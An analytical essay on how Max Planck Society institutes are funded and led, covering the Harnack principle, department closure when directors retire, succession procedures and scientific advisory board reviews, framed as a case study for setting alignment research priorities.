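# Department closure and external review in Max Planck institutes, and their use for alignment research

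## How Max Planck institutes are led and funded

The Max Planck Society is a German association that runs more than eighty institutes for basic research, mostly on public money. It gives each director a department, a long-term budget and the freedom to decide what to study. When a director retires, the Society closes the department, and every few years a board of outside scientists reviews the institute. Both procedures bear on an old difficulty in organising research, which is that scientists need long and secure support to attempt hard problems, but the same security can keep work going after it has stopped being worth the money. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, faces this difficulty too. Its priorities can change within a year or two, while a Max Planck directorship can last for decades.

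### Institutes, departments and directors

The Max Planck Society was founded in 1948 as the successor to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which dated from 1911. It is legally a private non-profit association and is based in Munich. Its *Facts and Figures* page lists 84 institutes and research facilities at the start of 2024, five of them outside Germany. Their subjects range from particle physics to comparative law. The Society employed an average of 20,185 people in 2025, according to its annual accounts (*Jahresabschluss*). About 6,600 were scientists and another 3,300 were doctoral researchers.

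An institute usually has several departments, each built around one director. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne is a small example. The institute's *Facts and Figures* page lists 48 researchers, including only two directors, three research group leaders, twenty senior or postdoctoral researchers and sixteen doctoral students. The institute's budget in 2024 was €6.9 million. The directors stay, but many of the other researchers will leave within a few years whatever happens to the institute's agenda. Even the leader of a Max Planck Research Group, a post for younger scientists with their own budget, normally has six years and the option of three more, according to the Max Planck Society's brochure *Insight must precede application*.

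The directors of a Max Planck institute run it together, but each decides what happens inside their own department. According to Research in Germany, an information site for foreign scientists, the heads of institutes have complete autonomy over staff, subject matter and partners.

Directors cannot appoint their own successors or found new departments. The Senate, the Society's highest decision-making body, makes those decisions and also decides whether to close departments or whole institutes. It includes both scientists and outsiders. According to the Max Planck Society, its members in 2025 included the federal research minister, the head of the metalworkers' union and the chief financial officer of Siemens. Before a scientific question reaches the Senate, one of three Sections prepares it and makes a recommendation. The Sections cover biology and medicine; physics, chemistry and technology;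 and the humanities and social sciences. Directors sit in them alongside elected staff scientists, so the people who advise on a department's future include close colleagues of the departing director.

### The Harnack principle

This way of organising research is usually called the Harnack principle, after Adolf von Harnack, the theologian who was the first president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. Under this principle, institutes are built around outstanding researchers, who then set the programme. In 1928 Harnack remarked that the director matters so much that the Society can be said to choose a director and build an institute around him. Laitko (2015), in *Das Harnack-Prinzip als institutionelles Markenzeichen*, traced all the popular versions of the principle to this remark. In 1930 Friedrich Glum, the Society's chief administrator, went further, writing that it should find the outstanding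 man before building the institute. Max Planck, Harnack's successor as president, added in 1932 that the director decides which tasks the institute takes up and answers for what it achieves, within the statutes and the budget.

Historians have been less sure that this amounts to a principle. Laitko reports that Rudolf Vierhaus, who knew the institution's history closely, could find no wording that would make the "Harnack principle" a strict concept, and proposed in 1989 that people stop using the phrase. Vierhaus also pointed out that many arguments went into every decision to found an institute, not only the quality of one person. The Max Planck Society also uses the term loosely. Its brochure explains the principle as excellence, academic freedom and the ability to innovate, which would fit almost any good research organisation. It seems best to treat the principle as a fair description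 of who sets the programme once a director is in place, but a much weaker guide to how the Society chooses its fields.

If the programme belongs to the person, it lasts about as long as the person's directorship. The Max Planck Society's accounts describe its leading scientists as appointed for life, which in practice means until they retire. Someone who becomes a director at 45 and stays to an ordinary retirement age will run a department for around twenty years. No outside body assigns the director a new topic during that time, and the Society has no standing commitment to continue the old one afterwards. The Society tells candidates on its recruitment page, *Director at Max Planck*, that a department closes when its director retires and then "generally" reopens under a newcomer with a different vision and programme.

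A research topic may last for less or more time than one director's tenure. The Harnack principle allows a director to change topic in mid-career, and some do. It also allows a successor to carry on with much the same work, though it doesn't require either.

### Core funding and project grants

German governments pay for research mainly through project funding and institutional funding. The *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation 2026* (2026), the federal government's research report, lists the Max Planck Society under institutional funding. Most institutional funding is core funding, which an institute receives every year without applying for a particular project. A project grant, by contrast, pays for a proposed piece of work over a fixed period, usually a few years.

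The federal government and the states split the Society's core funding equally, except at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, where the federal government pays 90%. Core funding came to €2,188 million in 2025. The funders had agreed to raise the budget by 3% that year, and the Society may carry some unspent money over into later years. This lets directors plan with more certainty than scientists who depend on successive grants.

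With a project grant, the researcher proposes a topic and the funder decides before the work begins whether to fund it. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) decided on 3,119 applications in 2025 and approved 749, or 24%, which is about its average rate since 2016. Applicants who were turned down had to rewrite their proposals, take them elsewhere or drop them.

Core funding lets the director choose research topics without a funder having to approve each new project. The Max Planck Society makes its one major advance judgement when it appoints the director. It looks for candidates whose earlier work shows originality and promise, according to its management report for 2023 (*Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2023*), and also considers the proposed research programme. This judgement of a person and a research direction is made once and has to hold for decades. After the appointment, the scientific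 advisory board, a panel of mostly outside scientists, regularly evaluates the institute, judging work that is already under way.

Grant funding and core funding differ most in what happens after a negative assessment. A rejected grant proposal costs the funder nothing further, and even an approved grant ends on a known date unless someone renews it. A core-funded department has staff, equipment and a director with a permanent appointment, so it carries on after a critical review if nobody acts. To change that, someone has to take resources away from a colleague, against resistance. By then the Society has usually also spent a good deal on the department, because it promises each new director the initial equipment. At the end of 2025, it expected such promises to cost it up to €159 million by 2030.

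Closure at retirement briefly reverses that default, because the department ends when its director leaves unless the Senate appoints someone new. This is the main reason to think closure might do something that review cannot, although a Senate that replaced nearly every director with someone similar could easily waste the opportunity.

Directors tend to stress the benefits of this arrangement. On the Society's recruitment page, Iyad Rahwan, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes "guaranteed funding and complete trust" and says that scientists there need not chase hot topics to secure money. A recruitment page is unlikely to include complaints, but his point is serious, because grant panels can favor fashionable and cautious work, and a scientist who depends on them may avoid anything slow or strange. However, a topic sometimes goes out of fashion because it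 has stopped producing much, and a director with guaranteed funding can keep working on it for longer than most scientists could.

### Directors also win outside grants

Besides receiving institutional funding, Max Planck institutes apply for project money from the federal government, the states, the European Union and private sources, so their scientists face grant panels beforehand as well as review after the fact. In 2025 the Society recorded €344 million in project grants and €2,212 million in institutional funding of all kinds. Project grants made up 13.5% of the two together, up from 12.6% in 2024. They grew by about 11% that year, while institutional funding grew by about 3%.

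These shares leave out smaller income such as licences and hospital fees, and they do not cover two institutes that are separate legal entities. They are also averages over very different institutes. The share is about 22% at the Institute for Plasma Physics and just under 13% for the rest of the Society. Some departments presumably take much more outside money than these averages, and some take hardly any.

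So outside panels do judge part of the work in advance, and a director whose proposals keep failing learns something from the rejections. But the director may not have to respond, because grants make up only 13.5% of the average department's funding. Losing all of them would hurt the department, mostly because it would lose some of its younger staff, but would not end the programme. A university group funded mainly by grants lacks this protection. The Max Planck arrangement is best described as core funding with a modest amount of grant competition on top, so any apparent effect of closure or review on research agendas is mixed with the effect of those grants.

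### Three forms of entrenchment

An entrenched agenda is a line of research that keeps its people and money after informed outsiders with no stake in the work would have moved them. A long-running agenda is not necessarily entrenched. Max Planck researchers took part in the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015, a hundred years after Einstein predicted them. In 1995, anyone who looked only at detections would have found none and might have called the whole search entrenched. The better test is what informed outsiders would have done with the money at the time. This is hard to judge because they disagree and are sometimes wrong, and because records usually show whether an agenda continued but seldom whether it should have.

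Entrenchment can also occur at different levels of the organisation, and a remedy at one level may do nothing at another.

The most familiar case is a director who does not change research direction. Closing the department is no help until the director retires, which may be fifteen years away. Before then, only the director's own judgement, the advisory board or the loss of outside grants could change the agenda. The relevant evidence is therefore what powers the written rules give reviewers and the Society's president during a directorship, and whether departments lost money or changed topic after critical reviews. A rule that boards must meet regularly shows only that reviews take place.

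An institute can also become entrenched by appointing successors in the same field, even if every director is new and excellent. Two of the 14 appointments in the Society's management report for 2023 show how much new directorships can differ. Frank Eisenhauer became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics after working there for years with the Nobel laureate Reinhard Genzel on instruments for observing the centre of the Milky Way. Karsten Borgwardt came from ETH Zurich to the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry to lead a department of machine learning and systems biology. This is too little evidence to call Eisenhauer's appointment entrenchment and Borgwardt's renewal. Eisenhauer's group had recently had several breakthroughs with its newest instrument, and informed outsiders might well have wanted more of the same work. Judging an institute requires comparing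 the field of each closed department with the field of its replacement over several retirements. Archival history and recent cases of institutes that changed direction can supply that record.

Finally, the Society as a whole can keep the same mix of fields. It has less reason to do so than a university, because it teaches no curriculum and so has no duty to keep a chair in each subject. Each Section also has a commission that watches for changes in international science. The Max Planck Society calls renewal through new appointments and realignment, a deliberate change of an institute's field, a constitutive part of its governance. This is a statement of intent, and testing it requires counts across all the institutes over decades. Closed fields matter at least as much as new ones in these counts, because an organisation whose budget grows can add subjects without giving any up. A single institute's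 record is not enough, since one institute may drop a field just as another takes it up.

Even a good record at all three levels would not show that closure was the cause. Directors might have changed topics anyway, and a growing budget might have paid for the new fields. Studies of fields that a leading scientist has left can help show whether the departure makes room for other people's ideas. Research institutes with different time limits, such as fixed terms for group leaders or an end date for the whole institute, give some idea of whether the limit has to be as long as a career.

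## What the rules say happens when a director retires

Planning for what replaces a department begins about three years before its director retires. This timing determines who writes the first plan, and so affects whether closure can prevent entrenched agendas. Under the Society's rules, the institute makes the first proposal, which people outside the institute then check, amend or reject.

### When a directorship ends

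In the Max Planck Society's legal language, directors are "Scientific Members" of their institute. They become emeritus members when they reach a "threshold age", according to the Society's statutes, the *Satzung der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2020). The statutes do not specify this age or provide for extending it. The Society's *Scientific Members and Emeriti* page refers to the statutory retirement age, which is rising in stages to 67 for German employees in general. Any extension would have to be based on separate rules or on the director's contract, which the President signs. Each added year postpones the next chance to change the department's field.

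A directorship can in principle end much sooner. Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974), the Senate should normally appoint directors to lead for seven years at a time. The Executive Committee, a small board chaired by the President, renews the appointment for another seven years unless it finds grounds to investigate. If it investigates, a committee of five scientists from outside the director's institute has three months to make a recommendation. The Executive Committee should follow a recommendation to renew, and a director who loses the post can appeal to the Senate.

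A director who serves for 22 years passes three of these renewal points. But renewal is the default each time, and a director whose term is not renewed stays on as a scientist with resources for independent work. The seven-year term therefore looks more like a safeguard against serious failure than a regular test of the research agenda.

### The plan for the vacant post

Under the Max Planck Society's *Regeln zum Berufungsverfahren* (2000), its rules for appointing directors, the President writes to the institute about three years before a director retires and asks for a plan for its future development. The plan has to consider the costs and choose between these courses:

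- refill the post, and either develop a new line of research or continue the existing one;
- set up something other than a directorship, such as an independent junior research group, possibly together with a university;
- close the department for good.

An institute that wants to continue a line of research unchanged has to give a special justification. This is the closest the rules come to a presumption against entrenchment, but it seems fairly weak. The rules set no standard for the justification, and few institutes would need to justify themselves, since almost any new director will change something. An institute that replaced a specialist with a younger one from the same subfield could easily describe the appointment as a new direction.

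The retiring director is also still one of the institute's directors when the President's letter arrives, and the rules of 2000 don't exclude them from the planning. The other directors will have to work with them for three more years, so it would take courage to propose in writing that the institute drop this colleague's field.

The Senate, which adopted the rules, seems to have anticipated part of this problem. The President asks the relevant Section to discuss the plan. With the priorities of the whole Society in mind, the Section should look for alternatives to the institute's proposals, especially at institutes with only one or two directors. At an institute with a single director, the departing director would otherwise be the plan's only author.

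### Who can approve or block a successor

Each Section's Perspective Commission follows changes in science and prepares the Section's recommendations on strategy. Every six years, the Max Planck Society carries out an extended evaluation, which compares institutes working in similar areas. Under the Society's evaluation rules, *Regelungen für das Fachbeiratswesen und Leitlinien für die Evaluation* (2023), the Section should then invite the panel of outside reviewers that made the comparison to the commission's next meeting. This lets the reviewers influence decisions about succession, though only as advisers.

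If the plan is to appoint a new director, the institute's remaining leadership proposes a candidate, the Section makes a recommendation and the Senate decides. The Max Planck Society's statutes bar the Senate from appointing anyone over the Section's objection. Section members who work at the institute cannot vote on the recommendation.

To abolish an independent department, the Senate needs two-thirds of the votes cast and must first hear the Section, though the Section cannot block the decision. The institute's scientists also have a right to be heard. Section members may not vote on appointing or removing directors at their own institute, but this ban does not cover abolishing departments, so the retiring director's colleagues may vote on whether the Section recommends abolition. The statutes do not mention the routine closing of a department at retirement. The two-thirds rule appears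 to apply only when the Senate removes a department from the institute altogether, not when one director's group closes and another replaces it.

The Senate can appoint a director by simple majority but needs two-thirds to abolish a department, so the rules make it easier to refill a department than to abolish it. This may matter less than it seems, because a post can presumably stay empty for a while without any vote, and two-thirds is not hard to reach when the President and the Section agree. The institute's right of proposal is probably the larger obstacle to a change of field. The Section can press for alternatives and the Senate can refuse a candidate, but the institute's current directors normally have to propose the new one.

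### Why the successor can come from another subject

Because the Max Planck Society has no curriculum to teach, it does not have to replace a director with someone in the same subject. According to *Dem Anwenden muss das Erkennen vorausgehen*, the German edition of its brochure, it can instead appoint people in entirely new fields, which often lie on the borders between disciplines.

The Max Planck Society can also have reason to leave a field that has gone well. Its evaluation rules include the example of closing a department once universities have established the department's field. On this view, the Society should start work that universities are not yet doing and stop once they have taken it up. An outsider could think such a field very valuable and still want the Society to spend its money elsewhere. The Section's recommendation on a new director should therefore explain how the appointment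 relates to university research, as well as what it would add to the institute.

The appointment rules also encourage a wide search. In 2000 the Senate asked the Sections to survey candidates internationally, using public advertisements, open nominations or symposia where appropriate. It also wanted more outsiders on appointment committees or as referees. If an institute proposes only one candidate and the Section accepts, the Section should give a special justification. In one joint call, the Max Planck Society sought nominations for directors at 17 institutes, in subjects from animal behaviour to software systems. Such a call makes nominations from unexpected fields more likely, although the institute still chooses whom to propose.

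None of this obliges an institute to change its field. The Max Planck Society's *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2019*, its management report for that year, described renewal as the closure or realignment of institutes and departments. The same passage in the *Management Report 2023* refers to new appointments or realignment. This small change of wording does not prove a change of policy, but "new appointments" implies less change than closure, since a new director can work in the old field.

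### What remains after a department closes

A retired director loses the department but may still be able to lead a research group. The by-laws of the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology in Halle (Max-Planck-Institut für ethnologische Forschung, *Institutssatzung*, 2023) allow emeriti to lead groups that belong to no department. The Max Planck Society's *Organization* page for its largest institute, the multidisciplinary one in Göttingen, lists 13 departments, 10 emeritus groups led by retired directors and 25 other research groups.

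That count does not measure the size of the emeritus groups. Some may consist of only a retired director and an assistant, which would hardly limit a new agenda. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin has listed four former directors as active. One of them, Jürgen Baumert, led its centre for educational research from 1996 to 2010 and afterwards advised the federal government and several states. Such work presumably costs the institute little.

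The statutes let emeriti attend Section meetings as guests and give advice, but do not entitle them to staff or money. The "necessary work resources" in the 1974 rules appear to be for directors whose seven-year term the Society does not renew, rather than for those who retire normally. An emeritus group therefore depends largely on what the institute will provide, and some of the directors who decide this may owe their own appointments partly to the emeritus. The scientific advisory board can include emeritus groups in its external review.

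Permanent staff remain as well. Institutes generally are not separate legal entities, so their employees have contracts with the Society, and those contracts do not end when the department closes. At the Max-Planck-Institut für ethnologische Forschung, the directors must agree unanimously before a scientist can have a permanent contract, which is sensible because the scientist may well outlast the director who wanted them. The Society's *W2 Leitlinien*, its guidelines for fixed-term group leaders, say that an institute may set aside one of its own permanent staff positions as a fallback for a group leader, although the normal outcome is a move to a job elsewhere.

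A new director may therefore inherit people trained for the old programme. This probably slows a change of field more than it prevents one, since most of a department's researchers are on fixed-term contracts and leave anyway.

Buildings and equipment belong to the institute, and shared workshops and service facilities usually sit outside the departments. This can favour continuity even if no one intends it. If an institute already owns an expensive instrument, a successor who can use it will cost less than one who needs something new, and those planning the post have to consider costs. This effect is probably stronger in experimental physics than in history or law.

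### The closing of Jürgen Renn's department

A recent case in Berlin shows how long a closure can take. The historian of science Jürgen Renn founded a department at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in 1994 and led it until 2023. According to the institute's *Closure of the Department "Structural Changes in Systems of Knowledge"* (2025), the Society had appointed him in June 2022 as founding director of the new Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology in Jena. Etienne Benson, who directed another department in Berlin, was acting head of Renn's department in its last year, with help from the research group leader Matteo Valleriani. The department closed on 31 December 2024, two and a half years after Renn's new appointment.

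Renn left for another directorship rather than retiring, so his case is a poor guide to how an institute plans for a retirement. It does show that a department can stay open for a year or so after its director leaves, presumably so that staff can finish projects and find other work.

It also shows how a count of closed departments can mislead. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes the Jena institute as the product of more than a decade of work in Berlin. In Jena, Renn continues to study the long-term evolution of knowledge, now in relation to the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human influence on the Earth. The closure freed a place in Berlin, but the research programme continued in Jena with a change of emphasis and much more room to grow. A count of departments would show only a closure in Berlin and an opening in Jena.

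### How quickly departments turn over

A simple calculation gives a sense of how often retirement can reopen a post. The numbers are an illustration and not the Society's own figures. Suppose that every director serves *T* years, that a successor starts at once, and that retirements fall evenly over time. The ages of the departments then run evenly from 0 to *T*, so the share of departments less than *k* years old is

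*k* / *T*.

With *T* = 22, about 14% of departments (3/22) are under three years old, and more than half have existed for at least ten years. If there are 300 directors' posts, about 14 (300/22) become vacant each year. At any time, about 41 directors are within three years of retirement, when their institutes should be planning what comes next.

These rates are slow for a field that changes quickly. If research priorities shift every two years, only about 9% of directors would take office between one shift and the next. Gaps between directors slow turnover further. If each post stood empty for two years, the cycle would last 24 years instead of 22, vacancies would fall to between 12 and 13 a year, and 25 of the 300 posts would be empty at any time.

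A vacancy allows a change of field but does not guarantee one. If half of all successors continued in their predecessor's field, a post would change field once every 44 years on average, not counting directors who change topic themselves.

The same arithmetic makes the Göttingen figures look surprising. Thirteen departments with 22-year directorships would produce about 0.6 retirements a year. At that steady rate, each emeritus group would have to last about 17 years for there to be ten at once. Some emeriti may carry on that long, but it seems more likely that several directors retired close together, or that the institute and its predecessors once had more departments.

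Evenly spaced retirements are a convenient assumption for the Society as a whole, but a single institute has only a few directors, so the timing of their departures matters a great deal. In an institute with four departments and evenly spaced retirements, one director leaves every five and a half years. When the first leaves, the other three have five and a half, eleven and sixteen and a half years left. They will naturally want a colleague who understands their work, shares their equipment and can supervise students with them. Replacing all four directors takes sixteen and a half years, from the first retirement to the fourth, and members of the old group will have helped to choose at least three of the four newcomers.

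If all four directors retire within three years, the Section can consider the institute as a whole, and the Senate can close it or move it to another subject without disrupting the work of a director who is staying. Control over proposals for new directors may also shift. At the institute in Halle, the board that makes these proposals includes acting heads, who are appointed by the Society's central bodies. If an institute like this had no directors left, the central bodies would in effect choose the people who make the proposals.

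The disadvantage of bunched retirements is the long wait between them. Averaged over a full cycle, 14% of departments are under three years old whether or not retirements are bunched, but the bunched institute gets all its opportunities at once and then none for almost two decades. A bad choice of field could last just as long. If the four new directors are of similar age, they will also retire together.

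The Society can influence this pattern to some extent. Its appointment rules require the Section to explain how a proposed appointment fits with later ones at the same institute. An acting head can also keep a department running, so the Society could wait until a colleague retires and decide on both posts together. On its recruitment page, the Society reports that many of its directors are retiring and presents this as a chance to hire people who will open up new fields. That chance is greatest where several directors retire from the same institute. When only one leaves, the remaining colleagues have a say in choosing the successor.

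## How scientific advisory boards evaluate an institute

The institute's scientific advisory board is the main outside check on a director's work between appointment and retirement. It visits about every three years and reports to the President, so a directorship of 22 years would include about seven visits. Whether these visits can change an entrenched research agenda depends on who the reviewers are, what the Society asks them, and what happens when their verdict is bad.

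### Why the Society set up the boards

The Max Planck Society has been adding scientific advisory boards since the 1970s and now has one at every institute, according to its *Scientific Advisory Boards* page. Its brochure *Evaluation* (2019) says the Society holds regular reviews to secure the quality of research and to account for the money it receives. The Max Planck Institute for Polymer Research's *Scientific Advisory Board* page also says that evaluations let the Society justify its funding.

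The Society has good reason to care about this justification. *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG*, a history by Balcar and Renn drawn from the Society's archives, describes the Society's fear that politicians would use any problem, such as a critical report from government auditors, to question its autonomy. This fear gives the Society a motive to run serious reviews, but also to keep bad results to itself. Renn is the director whose Berlin department closed in 2024, so he is writing about his own employer.

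Each board reviews only one institute, so the Society added the extended evaluation, held every six years, to look for common problems and unwanted duplication across related institutes. The Society also regards it as a safeguard against boards that are too close to the people they review.

The Max Planck Society's Senate adopted the current rules, the fifth version, on 17 March 2023, and the Society's website still lists them as valid. *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards and Guidelines for Evaluation* (2023) is an English translation for information, and only the German text is binding.

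The 2023 rules made reviews less frequent on paper, but the change in practice was probably small. The 2019 brochure described reviews of the past two years' work, with an extended evaluation at every third meeting. Boards now normally meet every three years, with an extended evaluation at every second meeting. In 2019, however, the Society had 86 institutes and research facilities and held up to 30 board visits a year, or about one visit per institute every 2.9 years. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics' *Boards and Committees* page lists visits in 2013, 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Scientific Advisory Board* page still describes a two-year rhythm.

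The President can shorten the evaluation cycle to two years, especially for an institute in transition. In justified cases, the President can also order an extra evaluation of an institute or a single research area, so the Society does not have to wait for the next regular visit if it suspects a problem.

### Who sits on a board

A board should normally have between five and fifteen members. In 2019 the Society had about 830 board members, or just under ten per institute. Members are internationally recognised scientists and, as a rule, do not work for the Society. Retired scientists and people from research institutions close to the institute should not normally join. The board for extraterrestrial physics, for example, has a chair from Oxford and members from Sydney, Trieste and MIT.

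The institute first sends the responsible Vice President at least two names for every vacant board seat, with a short reason for each. Everyone whose work the board will assess individually should help draw up this list. The Vice President checks the names for bias, can reject them or ask for more, and can add others, including suggestions from the existing board. The President then makes the final choice and may depart from the proposals. The institute can comment on the people selected, for instance if it doubts a reviewer's expertise or thinks the board does not cover all of its research.

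Board members normally serve for six years and can stay for another three, whereas in 2019 the maximum was six. About a third of the board should be new at each meeting. With three years between visits, a member who serves for nine years will normally attend three regular meetings, the same number that six years would have allowed under a two-year cycle. The chair has no fixed term and stays until the President appoints someone else.

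Under the conflict-of-interest rules, some ties normally exclude a reviewer, while the President and Vice President weigh others case by case. A reviewer can be excluded from the board entirely or only from evaluating one department or group.

| Tie between reviewer and institute | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Marriage, civil partnership or close family relationship | Exclusion |
| Supervision or employment up to the postdoctoral stage, until six years after it ended | Exclusion |
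| Current or planned close collaboration, scientific or economic | Exclusion |
| Reviewing each other's work within a year of the visit | Exclusion |
| Imminent move to the institute | Exclusion |
| Joint publications or joint supervision within six years | Case by case |
| Research stay at the other's institution within six years | Case by case |
| Rivalry or financial interests | Case by case |
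| Candidacy for a Max Planck directorship | Case by case; a sitting member is suspended until the decision |

These rules guard fairly well against personal loyalty, although a director's former doctoral student could join the board seven years after leaving. They are less effective against shared beliefs. A scientist who has never met the director but has built a career on the same approach has no conflict under the rules. One who works on a competing approach might, because the rules list competition as a possible conflict. The President could still appoint the competitor, but the institute would have grounds to object to the reviewer most likely to question its agenda.

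### From the status report to the written report

Before the visit, the institute writes a status report on its results, staff, money and plans. Each department has up to ten pages and each junior research group up to five. Each describes its research programme, assesses its own position in the field and lists its publications, marking no more than five as the most important. The report also covers outside grants, upcoming retirements and what became of junior scientists who left. In 2019 the whole package was 100 to 600 pages long, depending on the size of the institute.

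The reviewers first learn about the research agenda from the director's own account. They can ask for more information, and the visit gives them other sources. On the first day of the Society's three-day model schedule, the Vice President briefs the board, which then hears from the managing director, followed by talks from the directors and group leaders. On the second day, the board meets the doctoral researchers, postdocs and junior group leaders, and starts drafting its report. On the third, it finishes its deliberations, reports orally to the Vice President and gives the directors its feedback. The Vice President should always take part in the visit, but only board members attend the final deliberations.

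The Society gives the board guiding questions on scientific performance, management and leadership. Reviewers should judge mainly by quality, use numbers with care and give no grades. They should also allow scientists "reasonable opportunity to pursue new paths with an increased risk of failure". This protects the slow, unconventional work that core funding is meant to support. It also gives a director with few results an easy defence, because reviewers may be unable for years to tell a risky project that could still succeed from one that won't.

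Several of the questions could expose an entrenched agenda. The board assesses the significance, originality and potential impact of each department's research, and whether its medium-term programme is well reasoned. For the institute as a whole, it considers which ideas and fields have high potential, the institute's prospects given upcoming retirements, and whether to propose restructuring. However, none of the questions is directly about which lines of research the institute should stop, or whether the money would do more good in another field. A determined board can raise these points anyway, but a busy one that works through the list could write a thorough report without doing so.

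The chair must send the written report to the President within two months. The report must mark any recommendation that needs a response, and if members disagree about a recommendation or conclusion, it must record their different opinions. This lets a lone sceptic put an objection before the President even though they cannot stop the majority.

If the board considers its findings particularly problematic, the chair adds a confidential letter to the President. The President does not forward it to the institute's directors as a group, but its contents are discussed with the person concerned. The main report must allude to the same problems and not contradict the letter. The letter probably makes it easier for reviewers to be frank about a colleague they will keep meeting at conferences. The other directors, who will help plan the department's future, may therefore know only the milder account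 in the main report.

### The extended evaluation

For the extended evaluation, the President groups institutes into research fields, in consultation with the Vice Presidents and with the agreement of the Sections. The boards still review the institutes, but they look back over six years instead of three and put more weight on judging performance than on giving advice.

The President also appoints at least two rapporteurs for each research field. These are outside scientists who can assess the field as a whole, and they attend the board meetings at all of its institutes. They must not be members of any of those boards and should not have been in the previous six years. If possible, they should not have been rapporteurs for the Society before.

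The rapporteurs compare how the boards worked, including who was on them, what information the institutes supplied and how the reviewers applied the criteria. They do not evaluate the scientists separately, and they can add to a board's assessment of the research only to a limited extent. Their joint report also covers each institute's international visibility and the prospects of the field, and it may recommend restructuring.

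Once the boards have visited every institute in the field, the Research Field Commission meets. It consists of the rapporteurs, the chairs of the boards, the chair of the Section and the Vice President, who presides. In a field with five institutes and two rapporteurs, seven of the nine members would be board chairs or rapporteurs. The President attends as a guest. The commission discusses the results, the use of resources and any need to move money between institutes.

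This comparison makes it harder for one lenient board to protect a weak institute. Someone who has sat through five board meetings in two years will notice if one board praises work that another would have criticised. The comparison helps much less if the whole field is in decline. The commission considers reallocating resources "within a Research Field", so it compares a plasma physics institute with others in its field, and seldom with a law institute. Most of its members have also spent their careers in the field. A decision to shrink the field in favour of another would have to come from the Society's central bodies.

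### What can follow from a negative report

After each visit, the President asks the institute's directors for a detailed response to the board's report and forwards that response to the board's chair. The next status report and the managing director's opening talk at the next visit must both discuss what the institute did about the recommendations. Only about a third of the board changes between meetings, so if the institute did not follow a recommendation, most of the people who made it will be there to hear why.

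A director has to answer the recommendations but does not have to accept them. Under the Max Planck Society's rules, the recommendations do not affect directors' authority to decide what research to do in their own area, in what order, and how. The Society's 2019 brochure went further and stated that evaluators must not force their suggestions on the people they evaluate. The Society argues that reviews are useful only if the people under review accept the criteria and methods. Leaving the decision to the director seems right for most advice, because a director who knows the work better than any visitor will sometimes be right to ignore it. But persuasion is most likely to fail when an agenda is entrenched, because the director and informed outsiders then disagree about the value of the work.

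The rules provide for one financial sanction. If a board's judgement of performance is clearly negative, the Society can cut the budget of the department or research area as part of an extended evaluation, as a rule by at most 25% of the budget estimates. The President proposes the cut and the Executive Committee decides. According to the Max Planck Society's *Verwaltungsrat der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2026), the committee's members in July 2026 included Asifa Akhtar, a director at the institute for immunobiology and epigenetics in Freiburg, and Frank Appel, who chairs the supervisory board of Deutsche Telekom. So some fellow directors take part in the decision, but they do not make it alone.

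As a made-up example of such a cut, suppose a department has €3 million a year and spends €1.2 million of it on permanent staff and fixed running costs. A 25% cut takes €750,000. If the fixed costs cannot fall quickly, this comes out of the other €1.8 million, which pays for doctoral students, postdocs and new equipment, and reduces it by about 42%. But the department would still have €2.25 million, and the director could spend all of it on the same programme. A cut makes an entrenched agenda smaller without changing its direction, and it may mostly affect junior scientists who did not choose that agenda.

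The sanction is also slow. Extended evaluations happen every six years, so a department that starts to decline at a random moment will wait three years on average for the next one, and possibly almost six. A director who serves for 22 years will go through three or four. Three consecutive cuts of the full 25%, each applied to the already reduced budget, would leave a department with about 42% of its original money (0.75³), but the rules do not provide for such a series. The words "as a rule" do allow a larger cut in an exceptional case.

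These limited powers fit an organisation that relies mainly on choosing the right people. In 1995 Krull, in *The Max Planck experience of evaluation*, emphasised assessment before an appointment as well as regular assessment of ongoing work. If the appointment is the main test, later reviews can be closer to advice. Balcar and Renn see another reason for the weakness of central control in the power directors hold because they lead both the science and the institute. They consider this power the main structural obstacle to every attempt to strengthen central control.

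Reviews may matter more shortly before a director retires, because the department is about to close and the Society can follow a recommendation to leave a field without taking anything away from a sitting director. By 2019 the Society was asking institutes for their plans four years before a retirement, a year earlier than under the appointment rules of 2000. Since boards visit every three years, at least one visit should fall between the President's request for plans and the retirement, and in about two cases out of three (4/6) that period will include an extended evaluation. The board is supposed to consider forthcoming retirements in any case.

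The board can help make the case for a new field, but according to the Max Planck Society, its members take no part in the procedure for appointing the successor.

### Whether peers will question their own field

The Society is convinced that only scientists from the same or a similar field can judge basic research competently, and there are good reasons for this view. Outsiders can count papers and prizes, but they would struggle to tell a hard problem from a badly chosen one. In the 1990s, many of them might have given up on the search for gravitational waves. Specialists may also be the first to notice that a field has run out of ideas.

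But specialists have reasons not to write this down. If the Society closes a department in their field, the field loses positions for its students, a place to visit and some prestige. Most specialists presumably also believe in their field, or they would have left it. Ten reviewers with no personal connection to the director could correctly agree that a department is among the best in the world at what it does without considering whether that work is still worth doing. The Society concedes part of the problem in its 2019 brochure: in very specialised areas there are often few outstanding experts, and the links between them can be closer than seems good for an objective evaluation.

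The Society's main answer is that the President, not the institute, chooses the board. This power is real but hard to use often. If each board has ten members and about a third are new at each visit, 30 visits a year require about 100 appointments. No President can know the candidates in so many subjects. The Vice President and the administration can help, and according to the brochure, Vice Presidents seek further advice. Even so, the institute knows its field best and writes the first list. The institutes for extraterrestrial physics and for evolutionary biology both say simply that the President appoints their boards from the institute's proposals. This is weak evidence, since websites simplify, but it suggests that the President does not normally appoint people the institute did not propose.

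The rules also provide for members less closely connected with the institute's research, which seems the most promising safeguard against shared assumptions. A chemist on a physics board can ask why the Society should pay for another decade of the same measurements, and has no stake in the answer. But the rules set no minimum number, so a board of ten with only one such member would satisfy them. A single outsider may also hesitate to contradict nine experts on their own subject. Two or three could support each other and would still leave a large majority of specialists to judge the technical work.

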